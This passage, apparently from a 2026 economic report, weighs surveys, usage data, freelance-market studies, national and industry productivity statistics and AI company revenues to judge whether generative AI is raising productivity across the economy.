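- Share of firms using AI: 23 / 100 = 23 per cent.
- Share of employees whose firm uses AI: (180 + 1,050) / 3,000 = 41 per cent.
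- Share of employees who use AI daily: 0.25 × 1,230 / 3,000 = about 10 per cent.

An estimate of how much AI could be adding to output should start with the share of people who use it a lot, since only they can save much time with it. Firms' adoption rates are a poor guide to that share. About 70 per cent of euro area firms report some use of AI, but only 7 per cent describe their use as significant. Two thirds of the firms in an ECB study said that their employees used AI, but only about a quarter had invested in it, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). Some firms that hadn't invested may be getting good results from free or cheap tools, but few of them are likely to have reorganised their work, which is what brought the large gains from electricity.

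### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers. The most common use of AI at their firms was generating text, followed by creating visual content and processing data with machine learning. Larger, younger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI.

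More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. That average covers only the people who answered the survey, though it is sometimes quoted as the average for firms. Someone who used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and worked twice as fast during that time would get about 4 per cent more done, so even large gains per task would be hard to notice at that level of use.

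More than 90 per cent of the executives said AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent said it had had no effect on labour productivity. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI was creating value across the economy by the start of 2026, because executives see their firms' accounts and had no obvious reason to hide a success.

However, the survey defined labour productivity as sales per employee, which can miss gains that reach customers. The invented contract-review firm, for example, could halve the time per contract, keep all its lawyers and cut its price, and its sales per employee would fall. An executive might also not notice a 1 per cent gain among everything else that affects sales. Most of the three years the survey covered came before agents could do long office tasks.

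The same executives expect more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Change |
|---|---|
| Productivity, all four countries | +1.4% |
| Productivity, US firms | +2.25% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment, according to executives | −0.7% |
| Employment, according to US employees | +0.5% |

About half of the expected productivity gain comes from producing more and half from employing fewer people. The fall in employment would be equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. A 1.4 per cent gain in three years is small next to the claims AI companies make, but more than twice what Acemoglu forecast for ten. (His figure is for total factor productivity, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

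Firms have been good at predicting whether they will use AI, but its effect on productivity is harder to predict. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 per cent of American firms expected in early 2025 to be using AI six months later, and in late June the share that actually used it was about the same. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. Executives expect gains even though nine in ten had seen no effect. They could be right, because the tools have improved so much, but their forecast is not evidence that the gains have arrived.

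The average also doesn't show how widely executives expect the gains to spread. If firms were of equal size, an average productivity gain of 1.4 per cent could mean that every firm gained 1.4 per cent, or that one firm in ten gained 14 per cent and the others nothing. Only the first case would fit the claim that AI creates value across the whole economy.

### What workers report

Workers are more positive than executives. In the ECB's June 2026 survey, 56 per cent of people who used AI at work said they completed more work because of it, and 47 per cent said it improved the quality of their work, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). The questions were separate, so we can't tell how many people reported both.

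Users who saw no increase in output most often blamed the extra time they spent reviewing what AI produced. GDPval's cost formula predicts this problem. Others said that AI didn't suit their work or that they found it hard to keep control of the process. The survey didn't ask how long people spent on review, so it can't show whether better models are reducing that time.

An earlier ECB analysis, Sondermann's *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (2026), used a monthly survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries. The share of workers using AI doubled from 26 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). The ECB analysis found that the median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7 per cent of median working time.

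The 7.7 per cent applies only to some workers. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), 48.8 per cent of all workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the saving across everyone is

0.488 × 7.7% = 3.8% of working hours.

Output would rise by about 4 per cent if people spent all of that time producing more at their new speed, and by about 2 per cent if they spent half of it that way. The researchers also stress that the gain depends on how people use the time, and add that an employer has to be able to use the extra capacity. For example, a receptionist who finishes the emails early still has to wait for visitors.

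Even 2 per cent is hard to reconcile with the executives' answers. The workers answered about half a year later and in different countries, which explains part of the gap. They may also be overestimating, as METR's developers did. Or they may be saving the time they report but spending it on longer breaks, extra drafts or tasks that add little to sales. I think the last two explanations probably matter most, because all the large surveys rely on people's impressions and none measures what happened to the saved hours.

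The gains are also unevenly shared. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 6 per cent of the American workers surveyed were in the group that felt it had gained most from AI. Workers in that group were also relatively unworried about losing their jobs.

### Is the use broad, or mostly in software?

A test of breadth has to compare industries twice, first on how much they use AI and then on what they get from it.

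The gap in AI use between software and some other professional work is closing, at least in big companies. Among very large firms, Bonney and colleagues found adoption of 50 to 60 per cent in finance, professional services and the information sector, which includes software publishers. Across all American firms, adoption rises steadily with size, from about a fifth of the smallest to more than a third of the largest in August 2026, according to Census data charted in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*. Adoption is higher among the smallest computing firms than among many larger firms in other industries, and Fortune reports that more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use AI.

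These figures can't show how fast law or science is catching up. The professional services sector also includes accountants, research laboratories and software consultancies, so its average could rise without any change at law firms. The Census question was also reworded, so a consistent series began only in November 2025. Since then, the share of all firms using AI has risen from 17 per cent to about a quarter. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent up to May, so much of that increase came after May.

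Firms most often use AI for general business tasks such as sales, rather than in the four fields that AI companies advertise. Among American firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer business functions, and sales is the most common. In the European Union, 35 per cent of firms that use AI apply it to marketing and sales, 31 per cent to organising business processes and 23 per cent to accounting. Nearly every firm has to sell things, so this supports the idea that AI is useful in almost any industry. But it also makes rising adoption poor evidence that firms benefit from better scores in law or science.

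The gains from AI are less evenly spread than its use. An ECB study of euro area firms found no statistically significant difference in productivity between those that used AI and those that didn't, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Technology firms were the exception, as those that had adopted AI were more likely to report higher productivity, even with light use. Workers also report uneven gains across tasks. According to The Brussels Times, the gains are largest in programming, data analysis and automating repetitive work, and smaller in searching and drafting, which are more common uses.

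The lack of an overall difference is surprising, because productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, which should make users look better than non-users even if AI did nothing. But only about one in ten of the firms that use AI use it significantly, so the comparison is mostly between light users and non-users. A real gain among heavy users could easily disappear in the average. The technology firms could also be ahead for reasons other than AI.

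### What AI companies' usage data add

AI companies can see what people do with their products, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users and compared them with each user's occupation. It found that 16.8 per cent of work messages were about tasks from another occupation, such as a marketer fixing a website. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, the share was 43.5 per cent.

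Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of messages that were specific to an occupation at all:

| Type of work message | Share |
|---|---|
| Generic tasks that appear in many jobs | 61% |
| Tasks from the user's own occupation | 22% |
| Tasks from another occupation | 17% |

Most use of ChatGPT at work is therefore for general tasks rather than the expert work that professional benchmarks test. This partly supports the argument that AI spreads because jobs in every industry share tasks such as writing and looking things up. It also fits the ECB's finding that the most common uses bring modest gains.

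The 17 per cent could be valuable in a way that the forecasts leave out. A small-business owner who uses ChatGPT to review a contract may not be saving a lawyer's time, because the owner might never have hired one. The owner benefits from having the contract checked, but no lawyer's fee appears in the accounts. The review could also be worse than a lawyer's, with nobody qualified to notice.

OpenAI took users' occupations from their ChatGPT Business accounts, so the sample leaves out people who hadn't given a role. An AI model sorted the messages, and message counts don't measure how much each message was worth. The data probably also understate programming, since developers do much of their AI work in coding agents. Anthropic's 2025 conversations, in which programmers and scientists were heavily overrepresented, showed a very different mix. The mix depends so much on the product that neither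 company's data can represent the economy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, so researchers can now make some of these comparisons themselves.

### Deployments outside software

Results from real deployments are more useful than impressions if somebody measured them against a comparison group. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is still one of the best examples. It covered more than 5,000 customer-support agents, about 1,600 of whom got an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool solved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, on average, than those without it.

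A company's early figures can be right about speed but miss damage to quality that appears later, as happened at the payments company Klarna. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and had cut the time to solve a customer's problem from 11 minutes to less than 2. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting people for customer service again.

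In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office programs. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or a little over two hours a week, which is close to what workers told the ECB. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 licences more strictly, by comparing users with non-users on the same tasks. Copilot users were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, and the evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

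All these deployments used models that are now at least two years old, and models have improved a lot since then, particularly at spreadsheet work. The deployments are therefore more useful for learning how to measure results than for predicting what a current deployment would achieve.

### Freelance work as a check on real demand

Freelance markets give a different kind of evidence because clients there spend money. If AI can do a job well enough, clients should hire fewer freelancers for it, and they can cut back quickly because they have no permanent staff to reorganise.

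Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They scored each category of work for exposure to AI, based on the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They then compared how demand changed in more and less exposed categories after the release of ChatGPT. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all categories equally, such as a weak economy.

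Contracts in the most exposed categories fell by 7.0 per cent relative to unexposed ones. For example, if contracts in an unexposed category fell from 100 to 90, those in one of the most exposed categories would have fallen from 100 to about 84. In the last four quarters of the data, the relative fall was 9.6 per cent.

Most freelancers work in less exposed categories, so the effect on them is smaller. The average exposure was 0.252, about a third of the maximum. If the effect is proportional to exposure, as the model assumes, the average freelancer lost about 2 per cent of contracts relative to an unexposed one, and about 3 per cent in the last year. Clients did change what they buy, but the change is small for a technology that companies say can do most knowledge work.

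Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied what clients now look for. They predicted each freelancer's contracts from their profile and hourly rate, and measured how much each part contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed categories, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8 per cent, while that of price rose by 1.1 per cent. The fall in demand partly explains the first change, because the contributions have to add up to the prediction, but it doesn't explain the rise for price. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. We would expect this if AI helps weaker workers most, as several of the early trials found, since clients then have less reason to pay for experience.

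The study's gaps probably affect the size of the effect it finds. It covers only people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026, so it misses everyone who joined later and anyone who closed their account, perhaps because they ran out of work. It counts contracts but doesn't measure their value. Its exposure scores date from the first chatbots and ignore what agents can do with other software.

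Demand for freelancers with AI skills is growing on Upwork. Upwork (2026) told investors that clients spent $914 million through the company in the third quarter, of which $112 million, or about 12 per cent, went to these freelancers. That was 55 per cent, or roughly $40 million, more than a year earlier. But the company had earlier cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, partly because it expected "a heightened pace of AI-related automation", as PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026) reports. Automation wasn't the only cause of the cut, because changes to Google's search engine were also sending Upwork fewer clients.

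A November 2026 joint study by OpenAI and Upwork looks more closely at those AI-related projects. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives its main results, which compare AI-related postings with others in the same category and month.

| AI-related work compared with other work | Difference |
|---|---|
| Budgets for fixed-price projects | 52% higher |
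| Hourly rates in postings | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | 41% more |

Clients are therefore paying mostly for bigger projects rather than higher hourly rates. This is good evidence that they want AI in their businesses enough to spend money on it, and that installing it takes a lot of human work. It is weaker evidence that AI pays off, since clients pay for the project before they know whether it does. The study also shows only a correlation, and clients with larger budgets may be more likely to ask for AI.

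It isn't clear that large projects are replacing small ones. Upwork reports that spending per contract grew 9 per cent to a record, and that the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7 per cent. But *The Upwork market in Q2 2026* (Ovcharenko, 2026) reports 448,118 new postings in the second quarter, 14.2 per cent fewer than in the first. Postings for fixed-price jobs above $5,000 fell fastest, by 18.8 per cent. Ovcharenko runs a company that tracks Upwork postings. The two sets of figures cover different quarters, and many postings never become contracts.

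A fall in freelance work is also ambiguous evidence of whether AI creates value across the economy. A client who used to pay a translator $500 and now pays someone $100 to check an AI's translation saves $400, and if the translator finds other work, the economy gains too. But freelance work would also fall if clients were accepting worse translations because they were cheap. Counts of contracts look the same in both cases, and so do the client's accounts until it loses a customer over a bad translation.

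## Looking for AI in national productivity figures

If AI helps firms across the economy get more done per hour, national output per hour should eventually grow faster than it otherwise would. In the latest figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Most economists who have looked for AI's part in recent growth think it is small so far, but an effect as large as AI could plausibly have had by now would be hard to see in these figures.

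### Measuring output per hour

BLS (2026) calculates labor productivity by dividing an index of real (price-adjusted) output by an index of the hours that everyone works, including owners and unpaid family members. The headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms and government.

Removing price changes is difficult when AI changes how people work. After its price cut, the invented contract-review firm handles the same number of contracts in half the hours and takes in 40 per cent less revenue. If statisticians record the lower price per contract, they correctly find that real output is unchanged and productivity has doubled. If they use a price index based on lawyers' hourly rates, which haven't changed, they find that real output has fallen by 40 per cent and productivity has risen by only 20 per cent (0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2).

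The quarterly figures are also volatile. BLS publishes them as yearly rates, which show how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), the latest rate is 3.6 per cent, and 0.3 per cent for manufacturing alone. The whole sector's output per hour therefore rose by about 0.9 per cent in three months.

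| Quarter | Growth in the quarter, as a yearly rate | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 4.1% (revised from 3.3%) | 1.5% |
| Third, 2025 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 1.8% (first estimate 2.8%) | 2.5% (first estimate 2.8%) |
| Third, 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The figures for the middle of 2025 come from Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fall*. For the last quarter of that year, BLS first reported growth of 2.8 per cent and later revised it to 1.8 per cent, the figure given in the trade paper Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Revisions can also change earlier figures, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) updates the national accounts every year and BLS then recalculates productivity (BLS 2026).

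Year-on-year growth in output per hour rose from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent in two quarters of 2025, and no technology spreads that fast. Ordinary business conditions can cause such a rise. When sales slow, firms keep staff who have less to do, so output per hour falls, and it rises again when orders return. It also rises if low-paid industries shed jobs, even if no worker has become more productive. Economists therefore prefer averages over several years, but these are hard to use for AI because most firms adopted it recently or haven't adopted it yet.

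### How big an effect to expect

A rough size check shows what to look for. Suppose that 15 per cent of working hours involve AI and that people produce 15 per cent more in those hours:

0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225

Output per hour ends up about 2.25 per cent higher than it would have been. If that gain is spread evenly over three years, it adds about 0.75 percentage points to growth each year. In the fourth year growth returns to its old rate, unless people use AI for more of their hours or gain more from it.

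| Share of hours with AI | Extra output in those hours | Total gain | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15% | 0.6% | 0.2 points |
| 15% | 15% | 2.25% | 0.75 points |
| 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 6.7 points |

The first row is roughly the effect we would expect if everyone used AI for 1.5 hours a week, the figure executives reported in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Nobody could detect an effect of 0.2 points a year in data that a single revision can change by 0.3 points. An effect of 0.75 points would be large, at over a third of the latest yearly growth, but it would take several years of data to distinguish it from a run of good years.

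The last two rows show why the national figures are strong evidence against very large effects, even though they can't confirm a modest one. If AI were already adding 2.5 points a year, measured productivity would be falling without it.

Surveys of time saved suggest relatively modest gains. In 2025, economists writing for the St. Louis Fed estimated that generative AI saved 1.6 per cent of all working hours in the United States, including the hours of people who didn't use it. They thought this could have raised productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT's release, or about half a point a year. The European Central Bank's survey of workers implied a larger time saving, about 3.8 per cent of all hours in the euro area.

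The European estimate is easier to check, because a gain that large should show in the productivity figures if workers turned the time they saved into output. But Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found that the recent rise in productivity is barely visible in continental Europe, Britain or Canada. People there can use the same models as Americans, so the time they report saving doesn't seem to be raising measured output.

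Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives for the Atlanta and Richmond Feds and found a similar gap, with measured gains lagging the gains executives perceive. The executives also said that AI helps them mainly through innovation and demand rather than lower costs. These gains are harder to measure than a smaller wage bill because statisticians have to put a value on new or better products.

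### The Federal Reserve staff paper

The most thorough recent assessment is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which the Federal Reserve Board published in November. In it, four of the Board's economists find that AI's effects on national productivity growth "appear to be small so far". Effects on jobs also look small and somewhat mixed. The clearest effects are on investment and prices. Spending on data centres has surged, and the prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to raise headline inflation.

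Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI. The timing supports this view. Haver Analytics dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Burn-Murdoch dates it to 2022, when interest rates were rising. In the middle of 2025, only about 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services, so AI is very unlikely to have started an upswing two years earlier.

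This argument is about how the pickup started, and it is weaker on why growth is still high. AI could have replaced the original causes as they faded, leaving total growth much the same. Baily, Byrne and colleagues raised a version of this possibility when they warned that older information technology may be contributing less than it did.

Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think AI will probably have "large and persistent" effects, because it meets the criteria for a general-purpose technology and already appears to speed up research. As an example of faster research, they cite AI's part in resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. They expect most of the change in the labour market to come later, and think productivity growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use AI.

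People on either side of the argument quote the two findings separately. The first deserves more weight as a description of 2026 because it comes from data, while the second is a judgement about the future. Carollo and colleagues did most of the analysis in June, before the autumn's models and much of this year's rise in adoption. The paper gives the views of its four writers, not the position of the Federal Reserve.

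Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, reads the evidence slightly more favourably. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), he says a small increase from AI is beginning to appear "if you squint", but calls the signs debatable.

### Twelve industries out of 64

Economists at the bank Morgan Stanley sort 64 industries by an academic measure of how far AI could affect the occupations in each, and class 12 as highly exposed. They measure productivity as output per employee rather than per hour, so their figures don't match the official ones exactly. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 summarises their 6 November report in *海外研选日报1109* (2026).

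| Year to | Growth in output per employee | From the 12 highly exposed industries | From the other 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.4% | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |

Highly exposed industries therefore produced 83 per cent of the growth, up from 58 per cent a year earlier. But total growth hasn't changed, so their share rose as much because the other industries slowed down as because the exposed ones sped up. If benefits were spreading from the industries that adopted AI early to the rest, the last column should be rising.

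Counting industries exaggerates how concentrated growth was, because industries differ in size. The 12 industries that produced 83 per cent of growth are 19 per cent of the total number, but they grew by 6.8 per cent on average and contributed 2.0 points, so they make up roughly 2.0 / 6.8 = 29 per cent of the economy. Growth is still very uneven when 29 per cent of the economy produces 83 per cent of it.

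Individual industries vary even more, according to 中金在线's *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩* (2026), another Chinese report on the same research.

| Industry | Output per employee, latest year |
|---|---|
| Data processing and internet publishing | +27.0% |
| Securities and investment | +17.6% |
| Publishing, including software | about +9% |
| Computer systems design | about +9% |
| Hospitals | +0.3% |
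| Construction | 0% |
| Legal services | −1.8% |
| Trucking | −11.4% |
| General merchandise shops | −11.8% |

The figures for software and finance are what advocates of AI would expect. The figures for law are not, although people expect AI to change law more than most industries, and law students gained a great deal from AI in experiments. Legal employment rose while output stood still. Productivity also fell in trucking and retail. Trucking's fall was 11 per cent in a year, and it is implausible that drivers became that much worse at their jobs. Swings in demand or in the data can clearly move an industry's figure by that much in either direction, so rises elsewhere in the table may not come from AI.

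This breakdown is evidence against the claim that AI is creating value across the whole economy now, since a broad gain should also be visible in hospitals, shops and building firms. It is weaker evidence about the future, because every earlier general-purpose technology reached some industries long before others. The breakdown also assigns growth to the industry that produces it, so if software became much cheaper to make and its price fell, the statistics could credit the software firms even though buyers benefited. But buyers that use the software well should also produce more per hour, and there is little sign of that in the 52 other industries.

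In March, Goldman Sachs economists likewise saw no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but they found gains of about 30 per cent in customer support and software development (described in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). In October they reported that American service and other non-manufacturing industries that rely more on AI have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment, though this correlation doesn't show that AI caused the weakness. Another Goldman estimate put employment in the most exposed industries about 10,000 jobs below trend over three months, a tiny number in a country with well over 100 million jobs.

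### Other reasons for fast growth in exposed industries

The exposed industries were growing faster than the rest before generative AI existed. Eric Basmajian of the forecasting firm EPB Research compared information, professional services and finance, as a group, with all other industries. The three together produce about a quarter of American private output.

| Growth in output per worker, per year | 2005 to 2022 | Since the end of 2022 | Speed-up |
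|---|---|---|---|
| Information, professional services and finance | 2.2% | about 5% | 2.8 points |
| Rest of the private economy | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.5 points |

If the 0.5 points is what would have happened everywhere without AI, the three sectors gained an extra 2.3 points a year. They produce a quarter of output, so that is about 0.6 points a year for the whole economy, close to the 0.75 in the size check. AI caused all of that gain only if nothing else affected those sectors differently, so 0.6 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

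Several other things did affect the figures, including hiring. Technology firms took on many staff during the pandemic and have cut back since, and productivity rises when fewer people produce the same output. In the information sector, real output rose by 35 per cent between late 2022 and mid-2026 while payrolls fell by 10 per cent, according to Human Resources Director. Output per job therefore rose by 50 per cent (1.35 / 0.90 = 1.5), and the smaller payroll accounts for 15 of those percentage points. AI may have let firms manage with fewer people, or they may never have needed the extra staff. In the spring, Morgan Stanley found similar employment trends in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI (Fortune, 2026). By November, about half of the highly exposed industries were losing jobs.

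Many of these industries also earn money from the AI boom itself. Statisticians often measure an industry's output as value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other industries. Suppose a law firm spends $10,000 on an AI service that turns out to be useless. The law firm's value added falls by $10,000 and the AI industry's rises by about as much. The economy has gained nothing, but the industry figures show growth in the AI industry, which is itself counted as exposed to AI, and decline in the legal industry. Securities firms have also been trading in a booming stock market. Furman calculates that seven companies tied to the data-centre boom produced about two fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's launch.

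Morgan Stanley's own explanation is capital deepening, which means that workers have more equipment each. Economists split growth in output per hour roughly like this:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

BLS puts labour's share of output at 52.9 per cent, the lowest since its series began in 1947, which leaves about 47 per cent for capital. If equipment and buildings per hour worked grow by 3 per cent a year, output per hour grows by 0.47 × 3 = 1.4 per cent even if total factor productivity doesn't grow. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that this is happening, since total factor productivity has stagnated while output per hour has risen steadily.

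Capital deepening can still involve AI, as when a firm buys computing power to run agents. But the buyer pays for all of that extra output through the cost of the equipment, whereas a rise in total factor productivity is a gain on top of the cost. This point shouldn't carry too much weight yet, because total factor productivity is what remains after subtracting several other estimates, so it includes all their errors.

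Official statisticians can't settle whether AI raises national productivity either. The American national accounts have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, estimate its effect indirectly from differences between industries. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the results change when they specify the model differently.

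### Data centres raise GDP before anyone uses them

GDP counts a new data centre as investment when a company builds it, even if no customer ever runs a model there. Suppose a company spends $1 billion, with $750 million going to imported chips and servers and $250 million to American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $1 billion, but imports are subtracted from GDP, so GDP rises by only $250 million.

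The investment boom looks far more important for growth if imports are not subtracted. The bank Jefferies calculates that investment in information-processing equipment, software and data centres contributed 1.39 of the 2.1 percentage points by which American GDP grew in the year to the third quarter. Such figures normally include spending on imported equipment. Furman instead ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom, assuming that 75 per cent of the extra spending goes on imports.

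| Effect by the third quarter of 2026 | GDP compared with no boom |
|---|---|
| Data-centre spending above its earlier trend | 1.3% of GDP |
| Effect of that spending on GDP | +0.3% |
| Effect including the stock market boom | +0.6% |

Furman's figures aren't directly comparable with the Jefferies figure, because they measure the total difference the boom has made since 2024, while Jefferies measures one year's growth and counts a wider range of spending. Furman's method is better for judging what the country gained, because it also includes effects such as higher interest rates that hold back housing. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) likewise finds that weaker housing investment is offsetting the pressure from data centres for now. Furman also notes that builders are spending 13 per cent less than a year ago on offices, factories and other commercial construction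 outside data centres and power, so some of the boom may have displaced other work.

The $250 million paid to the builders in the example raises GDP, but not necessarily productivity, because hours worked rise along with output. Productivity rises later, when the data centre is finished and earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year with a hundred or so employees. This probably explains part of the 27 per cent rise in data processing, and again it doesn't depend on whether customers get anything useful from the computing they buy.

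### The productivity J-curve

The best-known reason to expect gains despite weak figures is the productivity J-curve, proposed by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its work and retrain its staff before it benefits. The statistics count software and machines as investment but mostly leave out this kind of spending, so the firm seems to produce less in the same hours. When the new way of working starts to bring benefits, measured productivity rises more than actual productivity, because the figures left out the earlier investment. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like the letter J.

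Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods to redesign the work. From the third year on, all 100 produce goods again, each making 15 per cent more than before.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People producing goods | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Measured output | $10m | $9m | $9m | $11.5m |
| Measured growth in output per person | | −10% | 0% | +28% |
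| Output if the redesign counted as investment | $10m | $10m | $10m | $11.5m |
| True growth in output per person | | 0% | 0% | +15% |

Measured growth is too low in the first year, correct in the second because the firm's hidden spending is the same as the year before, and too high in the third. So hidden investment reduces measured growth only while it is increasing. To hide a gain of 0.75 percentage points a year for three years, it would have to rise by 0.75 per cent of output each year, reaching 2.25 per cent. Furman estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5 per cent of GDP, so firms would have to be spending almost as much on reorganisation.

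The United States so far seems unlikely to be at the bottom of a productivity J-curve, where unmeasured investment in a new technology makes productivity look lower than it is. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, much as the European Central Bank found in the euro area. A firm that buys chatbot licences and changes nothing else has made no unmeasured investment, so shallow use is a simpler explanation of small gains. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) similarly says to expect a minimal effect on national productivity while adoption is low. American productivity growth has also risen since 2022, whereas it should dip at the bottom of a J-curve.

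The theory fits better for the minority of firms that are rebuilding their work around AI, and it makes predictions about them that people can check:

- Firms that reorganise should at first do worse than similar firms that don't, and then overtake them.
- The gains should appear in total factor productivity and not only in output per hour.
- Hospitals, retailers and law firms should follow software companies after a few years.

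There would be good reason to doubt the J-curve if firms that had finished reorganising several years ago were no more productive than similar firms that had barely started, or if careful accounting found little hidden spending. Flat national figures alone can't refute it, because a believer can always answer that the dip isn't over. The theory is useful as a forecast only if people say in advance how long they would wait. The wait may be shorter than it was for electricity. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, note that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at the same stage. But downloading a chatbot takes minutes, and there is less reason to think that firms reorganise any faster than they used to.

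Forecasts of national growth are a poor test of AI's effect on productivity. Goldman Sachs expects output per hour to grow by about 2.3 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030. It grew by 2.1 per cent over the past year and, according to Haver Analytics, by 2.7 per cent a year between early 2023 and late 2025, so the forecast could come true even if AI contributed nothing further. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) published a guide to the data that would show a move from investment-led growth to a broader transformation. Of these data, the industry figures will probably be the most useful in the next year or two. Steady productivity growth in the 52 industries less exposed to AI would be much better evidence of broad value than another good quarter for national productivity.

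A recession would make AI's effect on national productivity harder to identify. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs points out that firms have historically done much of their automating, and the job cuts that go with it, in downturns. Output per hour rises whenever payrolls fall faster than sales, so a jump in productivity during the next recession could come from AI replacing workers or from firms laying off staff and asking the rest to do more.

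## Comparing AI's revenue with the profits of sellers and customers

If AI creates value across the economy, someone should be earning more because of it. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in revenue between July and September 2026, roughly five times as much as a year earlier. But Anthropic made a small operating loss in that quarter, OpenAI lost more than it took in, and most companies in McKinsey's latest survey report no effect of AI on their operating profit.

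### What a payment shows

A firm that keeps paying for a product presumably expects it to be worth at least its price, and often gets more. The hypothetical contract-review firm, for example, pays $5,000 a month for a tool that saves $50,000 of lawyers' time. Sales are therefore usually a minimum estimate of what a product is worth to its buyers. They are also better evidence than survey answers, because buyers have to spend money.

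The minimum holds only if buyers know what they are getting. A firm that tries AI to find out whether it works is paying for information, and it may stop once it knows. Some firms also don't control what they spend, because AI companies often charge by use and the bill depends on how much individual programmers use AI. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes corporations whose bills rose from almost nothing to $10 million in this way, and questions whether such revenue will last.

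Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion in April, or $2.5 billion a month. The client's spending would have been a fifth of that, so the account needs checking.

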